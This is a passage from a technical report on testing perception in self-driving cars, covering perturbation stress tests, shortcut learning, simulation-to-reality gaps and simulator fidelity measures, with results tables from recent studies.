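There is little public evidence of how many weaknesses either method finds. The safe.trAIn findings are examples of weaknesses, not a rate of discovery. To judge a method, an outsider would need to know how many confirmed weaknesses it found per million miles or per thousand labelled images, how many of these the ordinary test plan had missed, and how far the miss rate fell on new recordings after retraining. Only fleet operators have enough data to produce these figures.

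## Stress tests and the failures that good average scores hide

Searching a fleet's recordings can only find conditions that a car has already encountered, but in a stress test, engineers create the condition themselves. They take an input that the network handles well, change one thing, such as the amount of fog, and run the network again. If everything else stays the same, the change caused any new error.

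### Fog, glare and noise

The simplest changes to test images imitate bad weather and poor cameras. ImageNet-C, a collection of digitally degraded photographs, made such changes a standard test for image classifiers, and researchers later extended the method to detectors and complete driving systems. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) summarises early results in which detectors performed much worse under pixel noise, blur and changing weather.

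Most of these tests use stored images. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, also ran them on a moving car. Their software altered the sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat before the driving system received them, while the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with bends and parked cars. One of the two systems they tested was a camera network that outputs steering commands directly. They first measured on a recording how far each change shifted the network's steering, averaged over several strengths, and then drove the route with the change applied live. These are some of the results:

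| Change to the camera image | Steering error on the recording (mean squared) | On the road, at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Steered too erratically to start |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Ran wide in a bend about halfway |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Finished |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | Turned too sharply after 72% of the route |
| Filter that keeps only fine detail | 0.10 | Collided after 96% of the route |
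| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.10 | Finished |

On the recording, raindrops disturbed the steering eight times as much as pixelation, but on the road the car coped with the raindrops and failed with the pixelation. Across all the camera changes, the rank correlation between error on the recording and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. None of the five worst cases on the recording was among the five worst on the road. A recording can't show how errors build up, because a wrong steering command doesn't change where the recorded car goes.

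After retraining on altered images, the network completed all twelve test runs, which covered real sun glare, a wet road, mud on the windscreen and raindrops. The original network completed one. That is impressive for such crude alterations, but twelve runs without a failure are only enough to support a failure rate below about 22%, and the team trained and tested the network on the same street. The network was also small and based on a 2016 design.

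Much larger models react to such changes too. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action (VLA) model with 10 billion parameters. VLA models for driving build on a network pretrained on images and text, and output a driving path. Alpamayo R1 also gives a written reason for its path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj altered recordings of 1,996 driving scenes and compared the paths the model planned before and after the changes. On the unaltered recordings, the planned path was on average 2.00 metres from the one the car had taken.

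| Change to the camera images | Rise in average error | Plans that moved by more than 5 m on the paper's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 0.01 m | 18.8% |
| Dense fog | 0.09 m | 47.3% |
| Brightness cut to 40% | 0.05 m | 51.7% |
| Heavy noise | 0.30 m | 70.6% |

The 5-metre limit in the last column applies to the combined shift of 64 points along the path, calculated as √(d₁² + … + d₆₄²), where d₁ to d₆₄ are the shifts of the individual points. If all the points moved equally, the path would pass the limit when each had moved 5/√64, or about 0.6 metres, which is still a noticeable shift within a traffic lane. In dim light, more than half the plans exceeded the limit, but the average error rose by only 5 centimetres because the plans that improved nearly offset those that got worse. Many of the new plans may have been good, but an engineer who looked only at the average would not know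 that there was anything to check. The experiment used recordings, so it does not show what a car would have done.

### Unusual objects and poses

Some stress tests put something unfamiliar into the scene rather than changing the whole image, as weather does. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a change that the models had not encountered in training. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the altered routes. TransFuser++, which combines camera and lidar and was the best of the sensor-based models, fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. A hand-written driving program with access to the simulator's own data still succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes, so they were not unreasonably hard.

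Some of the failures were clearly in perception. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced pedestrians with animals, two of the models detected deer and zebras more reliably than pigs and crocodiles. One of the two, HiP-AD, was more likely to classify an animal as a pedestrian if it had visible, human-like legs. When the researchers turned parked cars to unusual angles, both models often predicted the standard angle.

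Other changes made models fail almost completely. On a 0-to-100 score combining driving quality and success, the four strongest models fell from around 100 to 0 when a wall blocked the road. Most of the walls carried a full-size picture of a road, and some models planned to drive into the picture. SimLingo, a model built on a vision-language network, fell from 98.5 to 19.7 when pedestrians walked along its lane, and collided in 87% of those runs.

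The models were robust to some changes. Three of the four handled stop signs partly covered with snow, stickers or other textures just as well as clean ones. Changes to whatever the car had to slow down for lowered their scores by only 7.2% on average, and most drove smoothly past irrelevant objects.

Developers can repair such weaknesses once they know about them. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) adds a layer of software around an existing driving model and extends it to the conditions in *Fail2Drive*. With the model AutoMoT, this raised the combined success rate on familiar and altered routes from 64% to 89%. Driving scores on routes held back from that work also rose, from 79.5 to 91.8. These gains show how well developers can handle a published list of unusual conditions, which a robotaxi developer does not have for the next city.

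### Relying on the wrong cue

*Fail2Drive* includes roadworks in CARLA, where a warning sign and a row of cones normally accompany a blocked lane. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0. When they removed the cones and left the sign, the planner PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0, even though the blockage was still there and PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones. It also swerved around a single mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, probably because a small object in that position resembles a cone.

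In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. Training reinforces any cue that lowers the average error, even one unrelated to the reason a person would give for the answer. In an early example from image recognition, a network labeled a monkey as a "person" after researchers pasted a guitar over it, since people usually hold the guitars in photographs.

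On nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, a simple network that received only data on the car's own motion matched planners that used cameras. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that those planners barely got worse when researchers blanked out their cameras. A car going straight at a steady speed will usually still be doing so a few seconds later, so the planners could score well with little use of the camera images. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) cites a related finding, that planners rely on road users who tend to be present when an expert driver takes some action but are not the reason for it. For example, a planner might learn from an expert driver to brake when the car in the next lane brakes, and miss the pedestrian both drivers were braking for.

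An ordinary test set drawn from the same source as the training data will not expose a shortcut, because the cue the network relies on accompanies the right answer there too. If 99% of roadworks have a warning sign, a network that relies on the sign can get up to 99% of the roadworks right. Testers would discover the problem only if they examined the few failures and noticed that the sign was missing.

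Even if a network relies on a shortcut, a failure rate measured on randomly sampled driving stays valid as long as the cue keeps accompanying the right answer. The estimate becomes wrong when the cue no longer does so, for instance because a new contractor puts out cones without signs. The company's ODD description would still list "roadworks", so nobody would have a reason to repeat the tests.

### Equal scores, different weaknesses

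Even without a misleading cue, many different functions fit the same training images equally well, and which one the training process produces depends partly on chance. D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in 2020. They trained the same kind of model repeatedly, varying details such as the random starting values, and found that models with practically equal test scores behaved differently under stress tests. Researchers have since used such tests on medical images, language and clinical predictions, according to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025).

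For driving, Fu and colleagues have made the broadest recent comparison. They ran eleven driving models, ten of them VLA models, on 12,146 recorded scenes and scored each model's plan for the next four seconds from 0 to 100. They then degraded the camera images and scored the plans again. Here are two pairs of models with similar scores on clean images:

| Model | Clean images | Brightness halved | Heavy image compression |
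|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive | 90.5 | 89.9 | 86.5 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.4 | 88.0 | 88.3 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 80.4 | 82.9 |
| OneVL | 88.9 | 88.2 | 88.1 |

Qwen-Drive and WAM-Flow score almost the same on clean images. Qwen-Drive is about two points better in dim light and nearly two points worse on compressed images, so neither can be called more robust in general. AutoVLA scores slightly higher than OneVL in good light but almost eight points lower in dim light.

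Artificial snow reversed the ranking within 17 of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven models and left the other 38 unchanged, which gives a rank correlation of (38 − 17)/55, or 0.38. A developer who chose between two of these models by their clean scores would pick the one that does worse in snow almost a third of the time.

These models differ in design and in the number of cameras they use, so the comparison is less controlled than D'Amour's. Fu and colleagues also trained two versions of one planner, the first on clean images only and the second with blurred and darkened images mixed in. Both scored the same on clean images, but blur and darkness lowered the first version's score by 2.20 points on average and the second's by only 0.38. The extra training also helped against motion blur, but did little against compression or noise. More worryingly, *What Matters for Scalable and Robust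 Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that leaving out altered camera views during training barely changed a planner's error on recorded data, but increased its infractions involving stationary objects 5.7-fold in simulated driving.

A statistical bound from random testing holds only for the network that was on the car during the tests. A retrained network with the same score may handle dusk differently, so the bound does not apply to it.

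### Flicker between similar frames

A network's results can also be inconsistent from one video frame to the next. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) tested two common types of detector on video. Small natural changes between neighbouring frames lowered their average precision by 12 to 15 points, and the detectors misplaced objects as well as misclassifying them. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) measured detectors' frame-to-frame consistency at 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the video dataset.

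Flicker persists in newer and larger models. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) examined models that assign a class to every pixel of a drone's video. In one model, about 30% of pixels changed class between one sampled frame and the next, and correcting for the drone's own movement reduced this only to 26%. Drone footage differs too much from a car's view for these figures to apply to driving.

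*Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, shows how a tracker can make flicker worse. Slight blur or a change in lighting may push an object's score below the threshold for a single frame. If the tracker then deletes the object and requires several new detections before reporting it again, one missed frame becomes a gap of several frames. *Albireo* therefore keeps an object that the detector recently found with high confidence for up to two missed frames. *Albireo* also tested windows of five and eight frames, but accuracy fell because boxes stayed on the screen after the objects had gone. At ten frames per second, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres in two frames.

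### Patterns made to deceive

Some inputs are designed to make a network fail. Researchers have produced printed patterns that hide a traffic sign from a detector or make it detect a sign that isn't there, while a human driver would see only an odd sticker or poster.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published adversarial patterns on four commercial car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. The patterns worked in 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern (6.7%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original experiments on research networks. But where a pattern did work, it could work every time. The cars were ordinary consumer models with a sign-reading function, so the result is weak evidence about robotaxis, which may also use a map to locate stop signs.

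Deliberate deception doesn't fit the risk sum used for the rest of the ODD, because the probability of meeting a deceptive pattern depends on what people decide to do after they learn that one works. Even a billion miles driven without meeting such a pattern couldn't be used to estimate how likely one is after somebody publishes it. Abrecht and colleagues warn that training a network to resist deceptive inputs may reduce its accuracy on normal images or its robustness to some ordinary corruptions.

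### Failures that nobody can name a trigger for

For a tester, these failures differ mainly in what it would take to find them:

| What sets off the failure | Examples | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that someone could name | Darkness, a car parked at an odd angle, a pig on the road | Add the condition to the test plan |
| An unlikely combination | Glare at the entrance to a bend, a blocked lane with cones but no sign | Test combinations, or drive far enough to meet them |
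| Nothing that people can describe | An object lost between two nearly identical frames | Random driving, or many small variations of the same scene |

The boundaries are not sharp. On the Passat's street, the failures clustered at particular places, including the bends in the middle of the route. The system might well have passed a test of glare on a straight road, since the problem appeared only when glare was combined with a bend. Deceptive patterns are hard to classify because, even when the trigger is clearly a sticker, it is hard to say what distinguishes a harmful sticker from a harmless one.

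No study appears to sort a perception network's failures in this way and count them. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, although they tested complete driving systems. In their simulated scenes, a car must merge or cross ahead of an approaching vehicle while another vehicle stands further along the car's path. Placing both vehicles further away makes the scene easier, because any safe way of driving the harder version is also safe in the easier one. A consistent driving system that passes the harder version should therefore pass the easier one.

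All four end-to-end AI systems tested broke this rule in at least one manoeuvre. The table separates these failures from the easily understood ones, in which the system misjudged a tight gap. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| System and manoeuvre | Misjudged a tight gap | Failed an easier case after passing a harder one | Share of these failures with no evident reason |
|---|---|---|---|
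| InterFuser, merging | 5.1% of tests | 1.7% of tests | 25% |
| InterFuser, changing lane | 12.5% | 3.8% | 23% |
| MILE, crossing at traffic lights | 16.0% | 7.3% | 31% |
| Transfuser, merging | 6.8% | 4.2% | 38% |
| LMDrive, merging | 2.5% | 4.9% | 66% |

The puzzling failures appeared in five of the 16 combinations of four systems and four manoeuvres. They could not appear in another six, because the system either failed every test or never started moving. Of four conventional modular systems, only one showed such failures, in 3.9% of its lane changes.

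Where failures without a known trigger occurred, they made up between a quarter and two thirds of all failures. These percentages come from deliberately difficult simulator tests of research software, so they don't show how often a commercial car would fail. They also cover planning as well as perception. An engineer who investigates a failure with no evident reason may find an ordinary one, such as a vehicle hidden behind a post at exactly that distance. The frame-to-frame figures for detectors are no better a measure of such failures, because neighbouring frames differ slightly and some of those differences could count as triggers.

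Even a small group of this kind complicates testing, because engineers like to test the worst case and assume that milder ones are safe. Li and colleagues conclude that this assumption does not hold for such systems. In one merging test, LMDrive pulled out safely ahead of a car 35 metres away. When the testers added a second car behind that one, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The error was a cautious one, but the second car should not have changed the decision.

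It also weakens the case for hand-picked scenarios, because testers can't anticipate a trigger that they can't describe. The remaining options are to sample a lot of real driving or to test many slight variations of each scene.

### Does the rest of the car absorb the errors?

Many engineers would argue that these failures matter little on the road, because a car's sensors capture a pedestrian in dozens of frames. A detector that misses the pedestrian in one frame may still detect them a tenth of a second later.

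Wang and colleagues found that sign readers in commercial cars commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. A pattern meant to hide a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. Some published patterns had seemed to succeed 50% to 90% of the time, but succeeded at most 6.6% of the time once the calculation included this memory. However, the memory makes false signs a worse problem, because the car retains even a single false detection.

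*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* supports the objection with a model of accident risk. In it, the car's driving policy dominates the risk, and perception failures add little because they are rare. The reasoning fits in one line. Let e be the probability that perception fails on a hazard, a the probability of an accident when perception works, and b the probability when it fails. The risk per hazard is

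(1 − e) · a + e · b

With invented values of e = 0.0001, a = 0.001 and b = 0.5, perception failures account for about 5% of the risk. If better planning reduces a to 0.00001, they account for 83%. The model's conclusion therefore depends on the values chosen, and it holds less well as the rest of the car improves.

Tests of complete systems are less reassuring. The Passat's second driving system used lidar and grouped the points into objects by their geometry, without a neural network. With one kind of artificial noise, it kept more than 90% of its detections on the recording at every noise strength, yet one run on the road ended in a collision after a tenth of the route. In the lidar runs that the car completed, the system detected nearby vehicles in at least 94% of frames on average. Vehicles still briefly disappeared from the detections, and Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that even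 these short gaps were enough to cause collisions. Planning software may keep changing the planned path when obstacles disappear and reappear in its input. Their results also support the objection in part, since several changes that badly disturbed perception had no visible effect on the drive.

Small errors can matter because driving has narrow margins. Fu and colleagues had a planner produce six plans for each scene. In 1.2% of scenes, the best and worst plans were within a metre of each other but their scores differed by at least 50 points out of 100. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) reports perception errors that look harmless on the usual metrics but still make planners fail in simulation. These errors were found by a deliberate search, which establishes that they exist but doesn't show that they are common.

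Extra sensors help only if the software uses them well. In *Fail2Drive*, TransFuser++ had the best overall score on the altered routes and was the only model with lidar. But it drove into obstacles that were clear in its lidar data, because the network had not learned to treat an unfamiliar shape as an obstacle. A network trained on camera and lidar data together can learn a single shortcut that makes both sensors ineffective, a common-cause failure. A separate lidar channel that brakes for any large solid shape in the lane would not share that weakness, though it would probably also brake for some harmless objects.

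The objection is therefore sound for brief, isolated errors in a system with memory or independent sensors, but weak for errors that last or recur. Developers can't learn which kind a given weakness will produce by testing the detector alone. The most direct way to find out is to alter the sensor data while the car drives, as the Passat team did, but the time available for each alteration limited what they could test. The lidar system had to receive each altered scan within 0.2 seconds, and one of the detailed models of falling snow took about 36 seconds per scan, so on the road they had to use faster and mostly cruder imitations.

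## Simulation and whether its results carry over to the road

Developers cannot ask a pedestrian in a dark coat to step in front of a moving car thousands of times, and waiting for such scenes to occur on the road is also impractical. If a wheelchair user crosses an unlit road in front of a car once in 100,000 miles, a developer would have to drive 300 million miles to collect the 3,000 encounters without a miss that support a miss rate below one in 1,000. In a simulator this takes 3,000 runs, which the developer can spread over many computers and repeat after every update. The simulator only helps to estimate how often the car fails in the scene, so developers still have to measure on the road how often the scene occurs.

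The drawback of simulation is that the street, the weather, the sensors and the other road users are all models. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) describes two ways in which differences between these models and reality can mislead testers. A simulator that is easier than the road hides real failures and creates false confidence, which can put an unsafe car on the road. One that is harder than the road, or unrealistic in some other way, produces false alarms, and engineers then waste time and money on faults that exist only in the simulator.

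### Replayed logs, rendered worlds and learned generators

The simplest method is to replay recordings from real drives. The images are real, so testers don't have to show that they look realistic. But the recordings are fixed, so the system's decisions don't affect what it receives next, which testers call an open loop.

Rendered simulation allows closed-loop testing, in which the car's actions affect what its sensors measure next. A simulator such as CARLA holds geometric models of streets, vehicles and people, and calculates what a camera or lidar would measure from the car's current position. Testers can stage any scene they can describe, but the scene includes only the reflections, raindrops and other details that somebody modelled. If the detector at the dark crossing fails because a wet road reflects the headlights, a simulator with slightly wrong reflections may never trigger the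 failure.

Learned generators are neural networks that produce sensor data. Some reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from new positions. Others, including diffusion models, turn a rough layout of a scene into a detailed image. Their output can look far more like a photograph than conventional computer graphics does. But a tester who uses one to evaluate a perception network relies on a second network that nobody can fully explain.

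Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, published since 2018, that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception scores, 96 compared driving behaviour, and only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Just 61 used more than one kind of measure. The review excludes industrial reports, so developers may have better evidence than they publish. In the open literature, evidence that a simulated image resembles a real one is much easier to find than evidence that a simulated test and a road test would give the same result.

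### Single images and whole drives

Many researchers have tested driving networks one image at a time, since this needs only a labelled dataset. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined whether the results predict what happens when the network drives, using two networks that turn camera images into steering angles. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) added a third network and extended the analysis.

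The study used 90 scenarios generated in a commercial simulator, enough to cover every pair of values for 32 attributes of the road, weather, vehicle and surroundings. In the single-image test, a network passed if its average steering error was less than 2.5°. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two limits were chosen to match, since a car heading 2.5° off course at 30 km/h drifts about one metre sideways over 22.5 metres, which takes 2.7 seconds.

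| Network | Unsafe drives out of 90 | Unsafe drives that passed the single-image test | Safe drives that failed the single-image test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 (53%) | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 (79%) | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 (70%) | 1 |

For every network, the single-image test missed more than half of the unsafe drives, and it almost never flagged a safe drive as unsafe. It missed them because small errors add up. In one scenario the network's steering was wrong by less than 1° in every image, yet when it drove, the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. A car that stays 1° off course at 30 km/h is a metre out of place after about seven seconds.

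Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as straight roads, in which offline testing would be good enough to replace online testing. Their best rule for predicting that the two would agree was right only 71% of the time.

The percentages are weak evidence about modern robotaxis, because the networks came from a public competition in 2016, drove badly in most of the scenarios, and were tested in a simulator. But errors can accumulate in any system whose output affects its next input. In the more recent tests with the Volkswagen Passat, error on a recording again predicted failure on the road poorly.

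### From a simulated car to a physical one

Closed-loop testing in a simulator doesn't show whether a physical car would behave the same way. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tried to find out using a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car, an 11-metre indoor track and a digital copy of both. They trained three lane-keeping network designs separately for the physical and simulated cars, and all six networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

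They then degraded the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur and fog, at five strengths each. This gave 285 pairs of virtual and physical tests. They scored each lap by whether the car left the track, whether it recovered and how early it failed:

| Outcome | Pairs of tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in both worlds | 165 | 58% |
| Worse in reality | 76 | 27% |
| Worse in simulation | 44 | 15% |

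The simulator thus underestimated the risk of failure more often than it overestimated it. The physical car failed in 25 of the 86 settings in which the virtual car completed its lap without a failure. But patterns designed to deceive the network did more damage in simulation than in reality in 16 of 36 pairs, and did more damage in reality in none, probably because noise in real images disrupts such patterns.

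To choose which physical tests to run, Stocco and colleagues measured each network's uncertainty during its simulated laps and repeated on the physical track only the successful settings in which uncertainty was above the median. This halved the number of physical tests and still found 21 of the 25 failures. In all four that it missed, the car left the track and could not get back.

The experiment ran one lap per setting in each world, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between laps. The networks in the two worlds were also trained on different images, so the experiment compared two development processes as well as two test tracks.

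A later experiment avoided the second problem by running the same software in every setting. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, again used a small car indoors, this time with obstacles on the track. They tested two driving systems, a camera-based neural network trained on real images and a modular system that located obstacles by lidar. They ran each system in full simulation, in reality and in two hybrids of these. In the first hybrid, a physical car moved around a real room while its software received simulated sensor data. In the second, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects inserted.

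On an easy course nothing failed anywhere. The harder conditions produced these failures:

| System and course | Reality | Full simulation | Physical car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

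Full simulation gave the wrong result in all three rows. For the camera network, it predicted too many failures on one course and too few on the other. Mixed reality matched the real number of failures in all three.

To find the source of the lidar system's failures, the researchers also bypassed perception and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight real runs then succeeded, as did all eight simulated ones, and the typical distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres. The simulator reproduced the car's motion reasonably well in this test, but it had left out the imperfections of real lidar data.

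With only four failures in 16 runs, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 8% of the time if the lidar system's true failure rate were the same in simulation and reality. The system also grouped lidar points by a conventional method, not with a neural network. Mixed reality puts no pedestrian at risk, because the pedestrian is virtual, but it requires a physical car and a real place to drive it, so it loses much of the speed that makes simulation attractive.

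Using a simulator only for comparisons requires less of it. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that results from *Fail2Drive* transfer directly to the road. The benchmark's paired routes isolate the effect of each alteration, which makes them well suited to finding weaknesses, but they do not give a failure rate that a developer could use in a safety case. The small-car experiments also suggest that even the effect of blur or an obstacle can differ between simulation and the physical world.

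### Risk Estimation Fidelity

A safety case needs to know how far a simulated failure rate might be from the real one. Zhao and colleagues, whose measure of failure per scenario appeared earlier, propose a test for this called Risk Estimation Fidelity. Let θ_road be the failure rate estimated from real scenarios and θ_sim the one estimated from simulated scenarios. The simulator passes if

Pr(|θ_sim − θ_road| < ε) > 1 − α

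Here ε is the largest difference the assessor will tolerate, and α is the accepted probability of exceeding it. The difference between the estimates comes from random variation in the road sample, random variation in the simulated sample, and the simulator's bias. More testing reduces the random variation, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator.

Zhao and colleagues give an example with invented numbers that counts near-misses as failures. A car has 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios on the road and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones. The estimated rates are 3.4% and 2.25%, a difference of 1.15 percentage points. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the difference is less than 2 percentage points, so ε = 0.02 and α = 0.05.

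An estimated rate θ from n scenarios has a variance of about θ(1 − θ)/n. This comes to 6.57 × 10⁻⁵ for the road and 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ for the simulator. The variances add, and the square root of their sum gives the difference a standard deviation of about 0.0088. If the difference follows a normal distribution centred on −0.0115, the probability that it lies between −0.02 and 0.02 is

Φ((0.02 + 0.0115)/0.0088) − Φ((−0.02 + 0.0115)/0.0088) ≈ 0.83

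where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is short of 0.95, so the simulator fails. The example continues with more simulated runs and then with a better simulator:

| Simulated runs | Near-misses | Simulated rate | Probability of being within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 0.83 |
| 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 0.91 |
| 2,000, after improving the simulator | 58 | 2.9% | Just over 0.95 |

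The developer can now run the improved simulator at scale. In the example, 50,000 runs produce 1,415 near-misses, a rate of 2.83% (95% confidence interval about 2.7% to 3.0%).

That narrow interval describes the simulator, not the road. The 500 road scenarios on their own are compatible with a rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and simulation cannot change that range. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for separate evidence that the simulator's physical models are right, and for further checks against road data after launch. Adjusting a simulator until it agrees with one small road sample is also risky, because the sample may be unrepresentative.

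The check is much weaker when failures are rare. If the car's true failure rate is one in 100,000 scenarios, there is a 99.5% chance that 500 road scenarios contain no failures. If the simulated runs contain none either, both estimated failure rates and their variances are zero, and the formula gives a probability of agreement of 1. Even a simulator in which the car could never fail would then pass with a perfect score. The tolerance of 2 percentage points is also too wide, at 2,000 times the true failure rate. To see 17 real failures, as in the example, the developer would need about 1.7 million road scenarios, which would remove most of the reason for simulating.

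Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation breaks down here and leave a Bayesian version to future work. They also point out that similar failure rates can come from different failures. A car might fail in glare on the road and in fog in the simulator, at the same overall rate. Their definition does not distinguish a simulator that produces too few failures from one that produces too many, although only the first is likely to lead to injuries.

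For now, the check is useful for near-misses and other common events. A simulator that fails it clearly needs attention, but if it passes, the developer still has to justify using near-misses to draw conclusions about deaths.

### The same output for a different reason

All these comparisons concern outcomes. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) at the University of Warwick ask whether a network that gives the same output for a real image and its simulated counterpart also uses the same parts of the scene to produce it. They call this property mechanism parity. If the network steers by the lane markings in one image and by something in the sky in the other, the outputs may no longer match when the weather changes.

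To find the evidence a network relies on, they keep its parameters frozen and search for a small change to the image that would alter its output. Let x be the original image, x′ the changed one and s the network's output expressed as a single number, such as a steering value. The search tries to minimise

(s(x′) − t)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

The target t is the original output shifted by 0.1. The first term pushes the output towards that target, the second keeps the image close to the original, and the third discourages speckled changes. After 60 or 80 steps, the method takes the smallest change that achieved at least 80% of the shift. The pixels that had to change most form a map of the evidence that determined the output. If most of the change lies along the lane markings, the network was using them.

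The researchers make one map for the real image and one for the synthetic image, reduce both to a 16 by 16 grid and average the squared differences between them. A second measure groups the evidence by type of object, using another network that labels road, poles, sky and so on, and shows which objects gained or lost influence.

The main test used 96 pairs of images. The real images came from KITTI, a well-known collection of recorded drives, and the synthetic ones came from ten image generators that worked from a virtual copy of the same scenes. Three networks processed the images. One predicted a steering angle, one marked the drivable area and one marked lane lines. This gave 96 × 10 × 3 = 2,880 cases.

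In 426 of these, or 14.8%, the synthetic image ranked high for appearance and for agreement in output, while the decisive evidence had shifted a lot. If the rankings were unrelated, about 13.5% of cases would fall into this group by chance, so the excess is only around 37 cases. "High" is also relative to the other cases. The lane-line example the researchers chose to illustrate the effect scored 0.20 out of 1 for agreement in output, which counted as high because the average was 0.12.

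The correlations are better evidence. If similar outputs meant similar evidence, greater agreement in output should go with a smaller shift, and the correlation should be strongly negative. Safaei and colleagues calculated it for the main test and for 60 further pairs from two scenes that they had kept out of the generators' training. They also repeated the held-out analysis with a second explanation method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and compared the shifts that the two methods found:

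| Network | Output agreement and evidence shift, main test | The same, held-out scenes | Correlation between the two explanation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

On the held-out scenes, the similarity between the network's outputs for a real and a synthetic image was practically no help in predicting whether it had used similar evidence for both, with all three correlations indistinguishable from zero. How closely the synthetic image resembled its target was little help either, except for the drivable-area network, where the correlation was −0.41.

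A poor measuring instrument could also produce correlations near zero. The last column gives some support to this objection, since the two explanation methods barely agree on which image pairs show a large shift for steering and lane lines. The drivable-area network is a more convincing case because the two methods do agree there, and the link between output and evidence is still weak.

The researchers also tested their method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained one copy of the steering network to read a small patch in the corner of the image, whose brightness indicated the correct steering angle, and trained another copy to keep using the road. They then set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network's output, which meant that comparing outputs could not tell them apart. The first copy's map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as chance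 would, compared with 0.7 times for the second. The first copy's map was also about twice as far from the original network's map as the second copy's was.

This is good evidence that the method can detect a large, deliberate shortcut in a steering network. A similar test did not work for the other two networks, so their results have less support. The measure also did not help to build better generators. Some of the ten were trained to preserve the decisive evidence, but their improvement over the plain version was not statistically significant, although an earlier study by the same group had reported an improvement. Three of the ten produced visibly broken images, but excluding them still left no link between output and evidence.

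The evidence is also narrow in scope. The main test covers three scenes, the held-out scenes come from the same collection, and all the evidence is from single camera images, with no lidar and no driving. Safaei and colleagues therefore propose the method only as a screen that can flag doubtful simulations for closer inspection, and they say that a good score does not certify a simulator. The method is fast, taking about a second per map and 50 minutes for the whole benchmark.

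Nobody has shown that the flagged cases matter for safety. A network might use the left lane marking in one image and the right one in the other, and drive equally well with either. Researchers could test this by repeating simulated tests with a physical car, some with large shifts in evidence and some with small ones, and counting how often the simulated result was wrong in each group. If it was wrong more often when the shift was large, partial explanation would have given testers information that the outputs alone did not.

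## What explaining the network adds to testing

The clearest evidence that explaining a network adds to testing it would be a perception failure that engineers found by looking inside the network after behavioural tests had missed it. There are few published candidates. The best come from a July 2026 analysis of driving models, but an ordinary test could have confirmed the same weaknesses if someone had thought to run it.

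### Four ways of looking inside

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it influenced an output. Suppose a detector has found a woman at a crossing. D-RISE, a method for object detectors, blacks out random parts of the image, runs the detector again and records how well it still finds her. Let M_i be the i-th mask, with 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it is black, and let f_i be the detector's response, which is the new box's overlap with the original one times its confidence. Apart from a constant factor, the heat map is

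S = Σ f_i · M_i

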